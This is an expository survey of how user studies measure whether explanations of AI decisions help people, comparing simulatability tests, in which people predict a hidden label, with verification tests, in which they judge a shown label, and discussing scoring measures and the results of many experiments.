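# Simulatability tests and predicted-label verification in user studies of AI explanations

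## The two tasks and what participants see in each

Researchers use two main kinds of experiment to find out whether an explanation of an AI system's decision helps the people who read it. In a simulatability test, participants try to predict the system's answer, which is hidden from them. In a verification test, they see the answer and judge whether it is right. The tests measure different abilities, and someone can do well at one and badly at the other.

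There is no agreed definition of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote that a formal one "remains elusive". In practice an explanation is whatever a study gives participants, over and above the case and the system's answer, to convey how the system got from one to the other. Four kinds recur:

- A heatmap colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the answer. GradCAM, one of four methods that Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested on nearly 1,000 people, produces explanations of this kind.
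- Feature weights attach a number to each attribute of a case, such as the acidity of a wine, and multiplying the weight by the attribute's value gives that attribute's push towards one answer or the other.
- Similar past examples are items from the system's training data that resemble the new case.
- Written reasons come from language models, either as step-by-step reasoning towards an answer or as a justification that the model produces afterwards. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both.

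### One photograph, three tasks

In an invented example, a photograph shows a house finch, a small brown bird with a red head and breast and streaked sides. A classifier (an AI system that assigns each input one label from a fixed list) labels it a purple finch, a species that looks very similar. House finch is the true label (the correct answer), and purple finch is the predicted label (the system's answer, right or wrong). The explanation is a heatmap that is brightest on the red breast.

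Simulation comes in a forward and a counterfactual form, so the photograph can serve in three tasks.

| Task | What participants see | What they answer | What scores as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | The photograph and the heatmap, but no label | Which species will the classifier name? | Purple finch, the predicted label |
| Counterfactual simulation | The photograph, the heatmap and the label "purple finch", then a copy of the photograph with the red plumage turned brown | Which species will the classifier name for the copy? | The classifier's actual output for the copy, say song sparrow |
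| Verification | The photograph, the heatmap and the label "purple finch" | Is the label right? | No, because the true label is house finch |

Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed both simulation tasks, specified that participants must reproduce the model's output "regardless of the true output", because they wanted to measure the explanation's quality independently of whether the model was right. A birdwatcher who correctly answers "house finch" in the forward task therefore gets the item wrong if the model gave a different label. Doshi-Velez and Kim placed the tasks in a middle tier of evaluation, cheaper than watching doctors or other experts use a system in their real work and closer to human needs than a score computed without human participants.

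The usual measure is simulation accuracy, the fraction of cases in which the participant's prediction p matches the AI's predicted label ŷ. It does not depend on the true label. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 200 people this way on 20 test cases each, in which they predicted whether a simulated AI would put a curve in Class A or Class B. The predicted label was hidden during the test because participants could otherwise have copied it. With two equally common classes, guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50%.

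In Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 version of counterfactual simulation, participants see a case, the model's output and an explanation, and have to work out what to change in the case to get a different output. In the finch example, they would decide which part of the photograph to repaint so that the classifier names a house finch. In Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), participants are instead given an edit and predict the model's output for the edited case, which is easier to run at scale than collecting and testing edits that participants devise themselves. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and the table above use this later definition.

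Researchers still use the older editing task, but its scores need to be interpreted separately. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people perform forward simulation and then the editing task on an AI that sorted either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. In the editing task, participants changed one of six attributes and scored a point if the AI's answer flipped. On the wine data, 43.6% of edits succeeded among participants who had learned from feature weights, compared with 26.8% among those who had learned from a decision tree, a branching set of rules. Reported forward accuracies ranged from about 64% to 79%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the lower editing scores to the backwards reasoning that an edit requires. This is plausible, but part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a random guess between two labels is right half the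 time, while a random edit to one attribute won't necessarily flip the answer that often.

The experiment in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) is a good model for verification with real photographs. Half of it used photographs of 200 bird species. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label with a confidence score and, in most conditions, up to five similar images from the training set. They answered yes or no to whether the label was correct. For each classifier, the researchers drew 300 photographs it had labelled correctly and 300 it had labelled incorrectly, so a participant who always answered yes could expect to be right about half the time.

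### What the system will answer, whether it is right, and what the participant would decide

These questions have different answers for the finch photograph. The system will predict purple finch, which is wrong, and a participant identifying the bird in a survey would ideally write house finch. Someone who knows birds but has never seen the classifier's predictions can get the survey entry right and still fail to predict the label. After watching the classifier call every red-breasted bird a purple finch, a participant can predict the label perfectly without being able to tell one finch from another.

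In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) formalize this distinction with three functions of a case x. The task decision boundary f(x) gives the true label, the model decision boundary g(x) gives the predicted label, and the model error z(x) is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they agree. They reviewed 32 papers with user studies and found that every quantitative measure of understanding concerned at least one of these functions. Both kinds of simulation measure people's understanding of g. Asking people whether they agree with a visible label measures their understanding of z, while asking for their own final decision measures their understanding of f.

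When there are only two possible labels, judging the label on the screen is the same as making the final decision, because if one label is wrong, the other must be right. But a participant choosing among 200 species who correctly rejects "purple finch" still has 199 candidates left. A yes-or-no verification score is therefore less informative about the final decision as the list of labels grows.

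In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), participants sorted photographs into two species of sparrow themselves and were scored against the true labels. People with no AI support got 73% right. Those who also saw the AI's label got 79%, which was not a statistically significant difference, and those who saw the label plus the visual features the AI had detected, such as a striped chest, got 82%. The AI's label was right for 80% of the photographs, so a participant who always copied it would have scored 80%. These scores measure how well people and the AI did together. They don't measure how well participants could predict the AI's label, because the task didn't involve predicting it.

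Which of the three questions a study should ask depends on its purpose. *CoAX* (2026) uses forward simulation, arguing that people need to understand an AI's predictions before they can work well with it. Baer and colleagues argue more cautiously that success at predicting the AI's output does not guarantee better joint decisions, but that an explanation that doesn't help people predict it in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

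### Two meanings of verification

The meaning of "verification" has changed. In some early studies, participants checked whether a system's output agreed with its explanation, while in most later ones they check whether the output is true. Suppose the finch classifier labels a house finch as a purple finch and gives the written rule "red breast and brown back, therefore purple finch". The right response is yes under the early meaning, because the label agrees with the rule, but no under the later meaning, because the label is wrong.

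In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) called verification an intrinsic task, meaning that people can complete it using only the input, the output and the explanation. They classed spotting when a system is about to make a mistake as an extrinsic task, because it also requires knowledge of the world. Later studies use "verification" for extrinsic tasks. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gave each participant eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and asked "Do you think the AI's answer is correct?" In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants used the original article, three retrieved passages or a written explanation to mark facts that an AI had extracted from science news articles as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the facts were wrong.

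In the best-known experiment that uses the early meaning, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2018), Lage, Chen and colleagues told participants that they were assisting a system that recommends meals to aliens, a subject on which nobody has prior knowledge. Each question showed observations about an alien and its surroundings (the input) and the alien's preferences (the explanation). The preferences were written as a decision set, a short list of if-then rules leading from weather and mood to kinds of food. In the simulation task, participants picked ingredients that would satisfy the alien. In the verification task, they saw a recommended meal and said whether it would satisfy the alien. In the counterfactual task, they also saw a change to one observation and said whether the alien's satisfaction with the meal would change. The researchers had written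 the rules by hand, and the rules were the only facts about the aliens' tastes, so a meal that agreed with the explanation could not turn out to be wrong.

Lage and colleagues ran three experiments, each making the rules harder in a different way: more and longer lines, more newly defined concepts, or more repetition of the same terms. They recruited 150 people for each. Many failed the practice questions, and the analysis covers only 59, 62 and 70 people in the three experiments, so the results describe people who could already follow the rules.

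Simulation was the fastest task in all three experiments and counterfactual questions were the slowest. Counterfactual questions took 14 to 20 seconds longer than simulation questions in the regression estimates, and verification took 4 to 15 seconds longer, though the 4-second difference could be chance. Participants also answered counterfactual questions least accurately, with odds of a correct answer about a fifth to a half of those for simulation. A longer version under the same title (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) added three parallel experiments on medicines for aliens and brought the total recruited to 900. Simulation was again the fastest task and counterfactual questions were again the least accurate, but verification was slower than counterfactual questions in the medicine experiment on new concepts.

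Participants took less time to produce an answer (simulation) than to check one (verification). Lage and colleagues suggest that verification and counterfactual questions both involve an extra checking step. Simulation may also have been faster because any valid combination of foods scored as correct, so participants could stop at the first one they found, and because the simulation question always came straight after a verification question, which gave them some practice. Practice cannot explain the counterfactual result, since those questions came last.

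It is doubtful how far the ranking applies to other explanations. The aliens' rules contained everything a participant needed to work out the answer, but a heatmap on a finch's breast does not. These timings give no reason to think that participants could quickly predict a classifier's output from such a heatmap.

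## Simulatability: predicting what the system will say

A simulation accuracy of 80% is not, by itself, evidence that an explanation works. The explanation may have helped, but participants may also have picked up the classifier's habits by watching it, or simply named the right species each time and profited from the classifier usually being right. Researchers therefore measure accuracy under two conditions and subtract:

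simulation gain = simulation accuracy with explanations − simulation accuracy without explanations

If people correctly predict 60% of a classifier's labels without heatmaps and 70% with them, the gain is 10 percentage points. A negative gain means people did worse with the explanations.

A ten-point gain in accuracy is harder to achieve from a baseline of 80% than from one of 50%, because there is less room for improvement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which used language models rather than people as predictors, therefore also divides the gain by the largest possible gain, which is 1 minus the accuracy without explanations. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 60% scores 0.2 and a rise from 80% to 90% scores 0.5. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) divides the accuracy with explanations by the accuracy without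 them. The same two rises then score 1.2 and about 1.13, which reverses their order. The ranking of two explanation methods with different baselines can therefore depend on the formula, so it helps when a study reports both raw accuracies.

"Without explanations" can also mean either that people never saw explanations or that they learned from them and then had to predict without them. In the wine and mushroom study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, every participant learned from explanations, and the researchers then withheld them on some trials. People who had learned from a decision tree predicted 78.7% of the mushroom labels with the tree in view and 63.9% without it. That gap of about 15 points measures how much people depended on seeing the tree while predicting. The study had no group that learned without explanations, so the gap can't be read as a gain over such a group. People who had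 learned from feature weights did about equally well with or without the weights in view, which the researchers take as a sign that weights are easier to remember than rules.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal set out to isolate the gain from everything else that might raise a participant's score. They used two classifiers, one that sorts excerpts from film reviews into positive and negative, and one that uses census records to label people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. The forward simulation test had four phases:

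1. Participants studied 16 cases, each with its true label and its predicted label but no explanation.
2. They predicted the classifier's labels for 16 or 32 new cases and could not look back at the first 16 while doing so.
3. They returned to the 16 study cases, which now came with explanations.
4. They predicted the labels of the same new cases a second time, again without explanations for those cases.

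The gain is the accuracy in the fourth phase minus the accuracy in the second.

Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a weighted sum to the classifier's behaviour around one case and lists the words or attributes with the largest weights. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the predicted label almost always stays the same. Prototype is itself a classifier, which labels a case by how similar it is to stored examples and shows the closest one. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would change the label. A Composite condition combined all four.

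Hase and Bansal built four controls into the design, and each one blocks a way of scoring well without understanding the classifier.

The explained cases and the test cases were different. A LIME explanation includes the classifier's estimated probability for each label, so anyone who saw it beside a test case could read the answer off. (Researchers still disagree about whether explanations should be absent at test time.)

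The baseline used the same study cases without explanations. Before seeing any explanation, participants correctly predicted about 63% of the classifier's labels on film reviews and 71% on census records. People learn a good deal about a classifier just by seeing what it does, and measuring accuracy only at the end would have made all of that learning look like an effect of the explanations.

The test cases contained equal numbers of right and wrong predicted labels. The two classifiers were right on 81% and 83% of ordinary test data, so a participant who always gave the true label, without considering the classifier, could have scored above 80% in simulation accuracy on an ordinary sample but would score only 50% on the balanced one.

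Finally, participants had to answer every item. Anchor's rules cover only some cases. If people could skip the others, a method with a few very narrow rules would have high accuracy on the few cases they attempted, even if it didn't help them predict the rest.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with another method and dataset, and the group gave 2,166 responses in total. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11.25 points, and Prototype raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.53 points, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. No other estimate was statistically significant. Several were close to zero, and Prototype's estimate for forward simulation was −2.6 points.

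Even the two positive results should be read with caution. Hase and Bansal analysed the same responses twice, once grouped by dataset and once by type of test, which gives 20 estimates. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 20 would look significant by chance even if no method helped anyone. The margins of error are also wide, so a method with an estimate near zero could still have a real effect of several points.

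Colin and colleagues object to the order of the phases in Hase and Bansal's study. Participants saw the study cases first without explanations and then with them, so their second round of predictions also benefited from seeing the cases twice. The objection seems right, because Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. But extra practice should raise every method's gain, so it can't explain why most of the gains were so small.

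Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict who would benefit. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct counterfactual prediction, and the range for census records was almost the same. A researcher relying on ratings alone would have picked Composite as one of the best methods, because its explanations received some of the highest ratings, but their estimated gain on census records was 0.3 points. The study may have been too small to detect a weak link between ratings and benefit.

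### When "same as before" is a good answer

Participants in a simulatability test must predict a label they cannot see. Counterfactual simulation fits this definition even though participants see a label, because that label belongs to the original case and they must predict the label of the altered one.

Showing participants the label, however, gives them a shortcut. Most small changes to a photograph don't affect the classifier's answer, so a participant can reply "same as before" to every item without using the explanation. Their accuracy then equals the share of altered cases in which the label stayed the same.

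Results from Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, illustrate how large that share can be. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as the user's own opinion about the answer, and compared a language model's answers with and without the hint. One set of hints changed the model's answer 35% of the time and another 16%, so "same as before" would have been right in 65% and 84% of cases. Hase and Potts therefore replaced plain accuracy for these cases with the geometric mean of two rates, the share of changed answers that the predictor recognized as changed and the share of unchanged answers that it recognized as unchanged. A predictor that always replies "same as before" gets zero on the first rate and so zero overall.

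Researchers can solve this problem by choosing altered cases so that the label is equally likely to change or stay the same. Hase and Bansal generated 10,000 altered versions of each case, ran the classifier on them, and picked one at random from those that kept the label or from those that changed it, with a 50% chance of each. A participant who always answers "same as before", or always answers "different from before", then scores 50% on average.

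Subtracting the baseline group's accuracy to get the simulation gain also helps, since people without explanations see the original label too and can use the same shortcut. But if 84% of labels stay the same and the baseline group always predicts no change, an explanation can add at most 16 points.

One of Hase and Bansal's items shows how an explanation can still help once the shortcut is gone. The classifier had labelled the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "pretty much sucks" with "mostly just bothers" and "has" with "looks". LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a smaller negative one. Since the positive words remained and a near-synonym had replaced the negative one, a careful reader could correctly infer that the label would stay positive. Among people with LIME or Prototype explanations, correct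 answers to this item rose from three out of six to five out of six.

On another item, the explanations gave participants little help. The classifier had labelled "a bittersweet film" positive, but it labelled the sentence negative after "bittersweet" became "teary" and two other words changed. Anchor's whole explanation was that the label holds when "bittersweet" is present. Participants had to predict the label when the word was absent, which the explanation did not cover, and only 7 of 13 answers were right.

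The altered sentence in that second item also contained the phrase "vibrant with devoid events", which no reviewer would write. Automatic edits often produce such text, and a classifier's response to nonsense may not resemble its response to real reviews. Mayne and colleagues avoid this by taking both members of a pair from real records, such as two patients who differ in one or two attributes. They also warn against cases too far from the original. Suppose a model's explanation is that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one, and the altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, people need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, and an explanation about hummingbirds could be accurate without including that.

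### Help with huskies and leaves, none with foxes

Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people online and analyzed the responses of the roughly 720 who passed the screening. They changed Hase and Bansal's forward test in several ways. Each person took part in only one condition, so nobody saw the same images twice. The researchers removed the true labels, because people predicting the classifier don't need them and may be distracted by them. Participants trained in three rounds of five images, each followed by a test on seven new ones. They could look back at the training images during the test, because some of Hase and Bansal's students had found it hard to remember what they had learned.

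The experiment compared six heatmap methods in three scenarios:

- A classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this.
- A classifier separated two families of leaves that look alike to anyone who isn't a botanist.
- A classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the images that participants saw were ones it had got wrong.

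Heatmaps helped in the first two scenarios. By the last round, people without heatmaps correctly predicted 63% of the husky and wolf labels, while people who had trained with GradCAM heatmaps predicted 84%. For the leaves, the baseline was 79%, and three methods produced statistically significant gains, to between 82% and 86%. No method produced a significant gain for the foxes. No single method was best in every scenario. Saliency, for example, was among the weakest for the huskies and among the strongest for the leaves.

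Another group trained with heatmaps that a program had computed from the image alone, without using the classifier. This group served as a kind of placebo control, which Hase and Bansal's study lacked. If colourful overlays helped by making people pay more attention, this group would have improved too. It did slightly worse than the baseline on huskies and foxes and slightly better on leaves, so attention does not explain GradCAM's 21-point gain. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the differences are too small and mixed to establish that.

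Colin and colleagues explain the fox result by saying that a heatmap shows where the classifier looked but not what it found there. With the huskies, the location is enough, because people who see that the highlighted area is snow have the rule. When the heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still have to guess which property of the ears matters. Colin and colleagues also measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps helped less when the regions looked more alike. This pattern fits their explanation, but it rests on only three scenarios, and the foxes differed from the other animals and leaves in more than one way. The classifier's mistakes on the foxes may have followed no rule that anyone could learn from 15 images.

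### Editing the input instead of predicting the output

In 2021 Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave 173 people a much closer look at a model by letting them edit its inputs. The model classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this, so they have few useful opinions of their own. For each review, participants first guessed the model's label. They then rewrote the review to make the model less confident in the label it had predicted, without changing the experience the review described. The model's label and confidence updated as they typed. On training reviews, but not test reviews, they also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the model. One test review followed every two training reviews, so that people had less to remember. In a 90-minute session, a typical participant saw the model respond to about 225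 different texts.

Even so, simulation accuracy hardly changed. One of the two models was linear, a very simple kind of text classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word. People who saw those weights as highlights correctly guessed 54.5% of its labels, against 53.1% for people who saw none, and the difference was not significant. For the other model, a neural network called BERT, the group without explanations guessed 57% correctly and the four groups with explanations guessed between 56% and 61%, with no significant differences. Participants always guessed before they saw the highlights for a review. The averages include their guesses on the earliest reviews, when they had learned very little, so a gain that appeared late would look smaller than it was.

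Some explanations did help people edit reviews to change a model's output. On test reviews for the linear model, people who had trained with the weights lowered its confidence by about 9 points, compared with 6 for people who had not, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The clearest effect came from an indirect explanation of BERT. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, used the imitator's weights to highlight words, and listed the 20 words that counted most towards each label. At test time, without the highlights or the list, this group lowered BERT's confidence by 24 points and flipped 32% of its labels. The group that had trained without explanations lowered it by 9 points and flipped 12%. However, the people who had trained with the highlights and list guessed BERT's labels no better than the other groups did.

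These results are compatible, because predicting a label requires weighing all the influential words in a review against each other, while pushing the label in one direction only requires remembering a few of them and adding or removing them. People can therefore have partial knowledge of the model even when their simulation gain is zero. The number of features to weigh also matters. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used only six attributes, and on the wine data, people who had learned from weights predicted 72.3% of labels from memory, against 63.9% for those who had learned from rules. On the mushroom data, with explanations in view, rules did better, at 78.7% against 65.6% for weights. A finding that weights or rules "work" therefore applies to a particular dataset and task.

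### Lowering the correctness of the explanation

An explanation can be useless because people can't make sense of it, or because it is wrong about the system. Developers usually use automated tests to check for the second fault, for example by deleting the pixels a heatmap marks as important and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls. Colin and colleagues found that such scores did not predict which heatmaps helped people. But their heatmaps differed in many respects, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of correctness.

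In March 2026, Baer and colleagues isolated the effect of an explanation's correctness in an experiment with simulated curves and two classes. Each curve was a randomly wandering line with one added feature, a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. The wandering also produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could hardly find the added feature without the heatmap. The heatmap marked the feature's position but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to look at the curve. To make an explanation less correct, the researchers slid the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature. At each level, about 50 people trained on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted labels for 20 more with the heatmap still visible.

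| Correctness of the heatmap | Mean simulation accuracy | Spread between people (standard deviation) | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

Simulation accuracy detected the badly wrong explanations. People with 70% correct heatmaps scored 14.6 points lower than people with fully correct ones, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 22 points. The effect of the milder error is unclear. People with 85% correct heatmaps scored 6.6 points lower than people with fully correct ones, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. Many real explanation methods may differ by about 6.6 points, and a study with 50 people per group could easily miss a difference of that size.

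Scores did not drop meaningfully further between 70% and 55% heatmap correctness, probably because they were already near chance. People who guess on all 20 curves would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the group with the least correct heatmaps was close to both figures. Once participants are guessing, their scores can't be used to distinguish a poor explanation from a worse one.

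A low score doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. With fully correct heatmaps, 28 of 51 people still predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 labels correctly, and many of them were near chance. When asked what the AI was using, some participants described only the coloured areas, apparently without having looked at the curve underneath. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a person has grasped the rule. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 labels correctly with fully correct heatmaps, 12 could name the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, because an abstract curve is hard to describe.

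Ratings were worse than predictions at showing whether people understood the AI. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although almost nobody in that group understood it. Within the fully correct group, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better, a link that Hase and Bansal had not found. This link mostly disappeared at lower levels of correctness.

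Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so their figures measure differences between explanations, not simulation gains. Their results don't show whether a heatmap at 55% correctness merely failed to help or distracted people from a feature they might otherwise have found.

### Loss in Value: partial credit for near misses

All of these scores treat a prediction as either right or wrong, which loses little information when there are only two labels. With 200 bird species, a participant who answers "house finch" when the classifier predicts "purple finch" scores zero, just like one who answers "albatross", although the first has understood more. As the list of possible answers grows, hardly anyone gets an item right, and differences between groups disappear.

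In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) asked 86 people to predict an AI player's next move on four occasions. The game was a version of noughts and crosses on 36 squares in which four in a row wins. The numbers who named the right square were 10, 3, 3 and 80. Because almost everybody got the same result on each occasion, right-or-wrong scoring revealed no significant difference between the eight groups, which had seen different combinations of explanations.

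Their proposal, Loss in Value, uses the AI's own estimates. Before it moves, this player gives each square a value V, its estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing if it plays there. The score for a prediction is then

Loss in Value = V(the move the AI chose) − V(the move the participant predicted)

A correct prediction loses nothing, and a wrong one loses more the lower the value the AI assigned to the predicted move. On the first occasion the AI's top two squares were nearly tied, at 0.2118 and 0.2009, so a participant who predicted the second-best lost 0.0109. On the second occasion the gap was wider, with values of 0.2438 and 0.2011, and the same mistake lost 0.0427, about four times as much. Right-or-wrong scoring treats the two mistakes alike, and so does Loss in Rank, a simpler variant that counts how many places down the AI's list the predicted move is.

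The idea is sensible, but its first results were weak. In the board game, Koujalgi and colleagues found one significant difference between groups, using Loss in Rank. They also rescored an older experiment, in which 124 people had predicted which of four regions an AI would attack, and found no significant differences with either measure.

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, had more success in a study with 69 people, 17 predictions and two versions of an explanation for the same kind of game. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a visible difference between the versions on one prediction, and Loss in Value scoring showed one on six. They judged these differences by eye from plots, so six is not a count of statistically significant results. But the extra detail led them to a fault in the newer version, which listed the five moves that the AI had rated highest on its previous turn. The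 list helped people predict the next move until a move changed the position sharply. The list was then out of date, and people who had it wrongly chose from it significantly more often than people who had never seen it.

Loss in Value needs a system that assigns a number to every option, as game-playing systems and many classifiers do. In the bird example, a classifier's probabilities would work: if it gave purple finch 0.45 and house finch 0.43, a participant who answered "house finch" would lose only 0.02. The loss is always calculated from the system's own values, so if the AI badly overrates a losing move, a participant who predicts that move gets nearly full credit. That is fair in a test of how well people know the AI, but it does not measure the harm that a wrong prediction would do in practice. A doctor who expects a system to report a harmless mole when it actually reports a melanoma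 would lose very little if the system gave the two nearly equal probabilities.

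## Verification: judging a label that is already shown

A doctor who reads "harmless mole" on a screen has to decide whether to believe the system's answer, not predict it. A verification test puts participants in the same position. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), verification differs from simulatability mainly in that it measures the decision about trust that people face once a system is in use. If people want explanations mainly to catch a system's errors, the most direct test is to show them some errors and count how many they catch.

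Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the answer. In their example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. A person given only that report must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path. This check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because a drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way through.

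This argument holds whether or not the AI found its answer by following the path it drew. An explanation can therefore help people verify answers while giving them a false idea of how the system works.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies, looking for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They judged that in 24 of them the explanation did not let people check the answer, and they could not credit the explanation with such a gain in any of the 24. In the other five, one on mazes and four on question answering, the explanation did allow checking and the pair did better than either alone. The split is very clean, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so hindsight may have contributed to it.

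### Four outcomes and three measures

A yes-or-no judgement of a label has four possible outcomes.

| | Participant accepts the label | Participant rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| The label is right | Correct judgement | Under-reliance |
| The label is wrong | Over-trust | Correct judgement |

Someone who accepts "purple finch" for the photograph of a house finch shows over-trust. If the classifier had correctly answered "house finch", rejecting that label would have been under-reliance. Three measures follow from the counts:

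verification accuracy = (right labels accepted + wrong labels rejected) ÷ all labels

over-trust rate = wrong labels accepted ÷ all wrong labels

under-reliance rate = right labels rejected ÷ all right labels

Accuracy combines the two rates, weighted by how often the system is right. If m is the share of labels that are right, then

verification accuracy = m × (1 − under-reliance rate) + (1 − m) × (1 − over-trust rate)

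Many studies report only some of these measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance (the more common name for over-trust) and only 8 reported under-reliance. The over-trust rate can mislead without the under-trust rate, because a participant who rejects every label has an over-trust rate of zero.

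The same name can also refer to different calculations, and figures from two studies are comparable only if the denominators match. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants made a decision before they saw the AI's. Raees and Papangelis's formula for over-reliance counts only the cases in which a person abandoned a correct decision for the AI's wrong one, and divides by all the cases in which the two initially disagreed. Suppose there are two possible labels and the AI is wrong on 20 of 100 cases. A participant initially disagrees with 14 of the wrong labels and 26 of the right ones, then switches to the AI's label on 4 of the 14. They end up accepting 10 of the 20 wrong labels, an over-trust rate of 50%. By Raees and Papangelis's formula, their over-reliance is 4 out of 40, or 10%.

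### How copying can score 80%

Suppose a system labels 80 of 100 cases correctly. One participant, the copier, accepts every label and so judges 80% of them correctly. Another, the checker, catches half of the errors but also rejects 15% of the right labels. The checker therefore accepts 68 of the 80 right labels and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 78%. The copier has the higher overall accuracy despite catching no errors.

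If half of the labels are right and half are wrong, the copier scores 50% and the checker 67.5%, although neither has changed their behaviour. With these rates, the copier scores higher whenever the system is right more than about 77% of the time, as many systems are.

Accepting every label can be reasonable if the system is right 80% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, because the person is then wrong only 20% of the time. But a missed melanoma usually does far more harm than an unnecessary second look at a harmless mole. The 80% accuracy also doesn't show whether an explanation helps people find errors. Researchers can detect blanket acceptance by testing people on equal numbers of right and wrong labels or by reporting over-trust and under-reliance rates separately.

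An unbalanced test can also reward participants who reject every solution. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave each of 125 students ten solutions to school mathematics problems, nine with a planted error and one without, so a student who rejected all ten would have scored 90%. Students who read the solutions as plain text judged 73.5% correctly, and those who stepped through them as an interactive diagram judged 85.6% correctly.

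Zhou and colleagues guarded against such guessing by also asking students to name the faulty step. Students named it correctly 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the diagram, so the diagram's advantage did not come from rejecting every solution. The paper reports the same overall test result, to two decimal places, for accuracy, locating errors and response time. This looks like a copying error, so the statistics need some caution. The separate comparisons between plain text and the diagram still favour the diagram on accuracy and locating errors. Each student saw only one sound solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about under-reliance.

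Balancing the labels does not remove the effect of prior knowledge, because someone who can work out the answer will spot a wrong one whatever the explanation. Zhu and colleagues therefore split both the right and the wrong answers by whether a reader judged them correctly without any justification, then average accuracy over the four groups with equal weight. A reader who always accepts the shown answer scores 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5.

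They calculated the measure mostly with language models as judges, but they also tested 19 students on competition mathematics. Each student judged eight answers with the model's working and eight without. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it. Each percentage comes from 152 judgements, so the difference is four judgements and is not evidence that the working did harm. The result does show that people can verify answers well without an explanation, which is why a verification study needs a group that sees only the label.

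### Everyday objects and dog breeds

The experiment with bird photographs described earlier had a predecessor that included such a group. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users and 11 experts to say yes or no to a classifier's labels. About half of the lay users judged photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of animals and everyday things, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence score. What else they saw depended on their group:

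- The confidence-only group saw nothing more.
- The GradCAM group saw a GradCAM heatmap.
- The Extremal Perturbation group saw a heatmap produced by searching for the set of pixels that gives the classifier the most confidence in its label.
- The salient-object group saw a heatmap of the main object in the photograph, made by a separate program that took no account of the classifier.
- The nearest-neighbours group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph in the classifier's internal representation.

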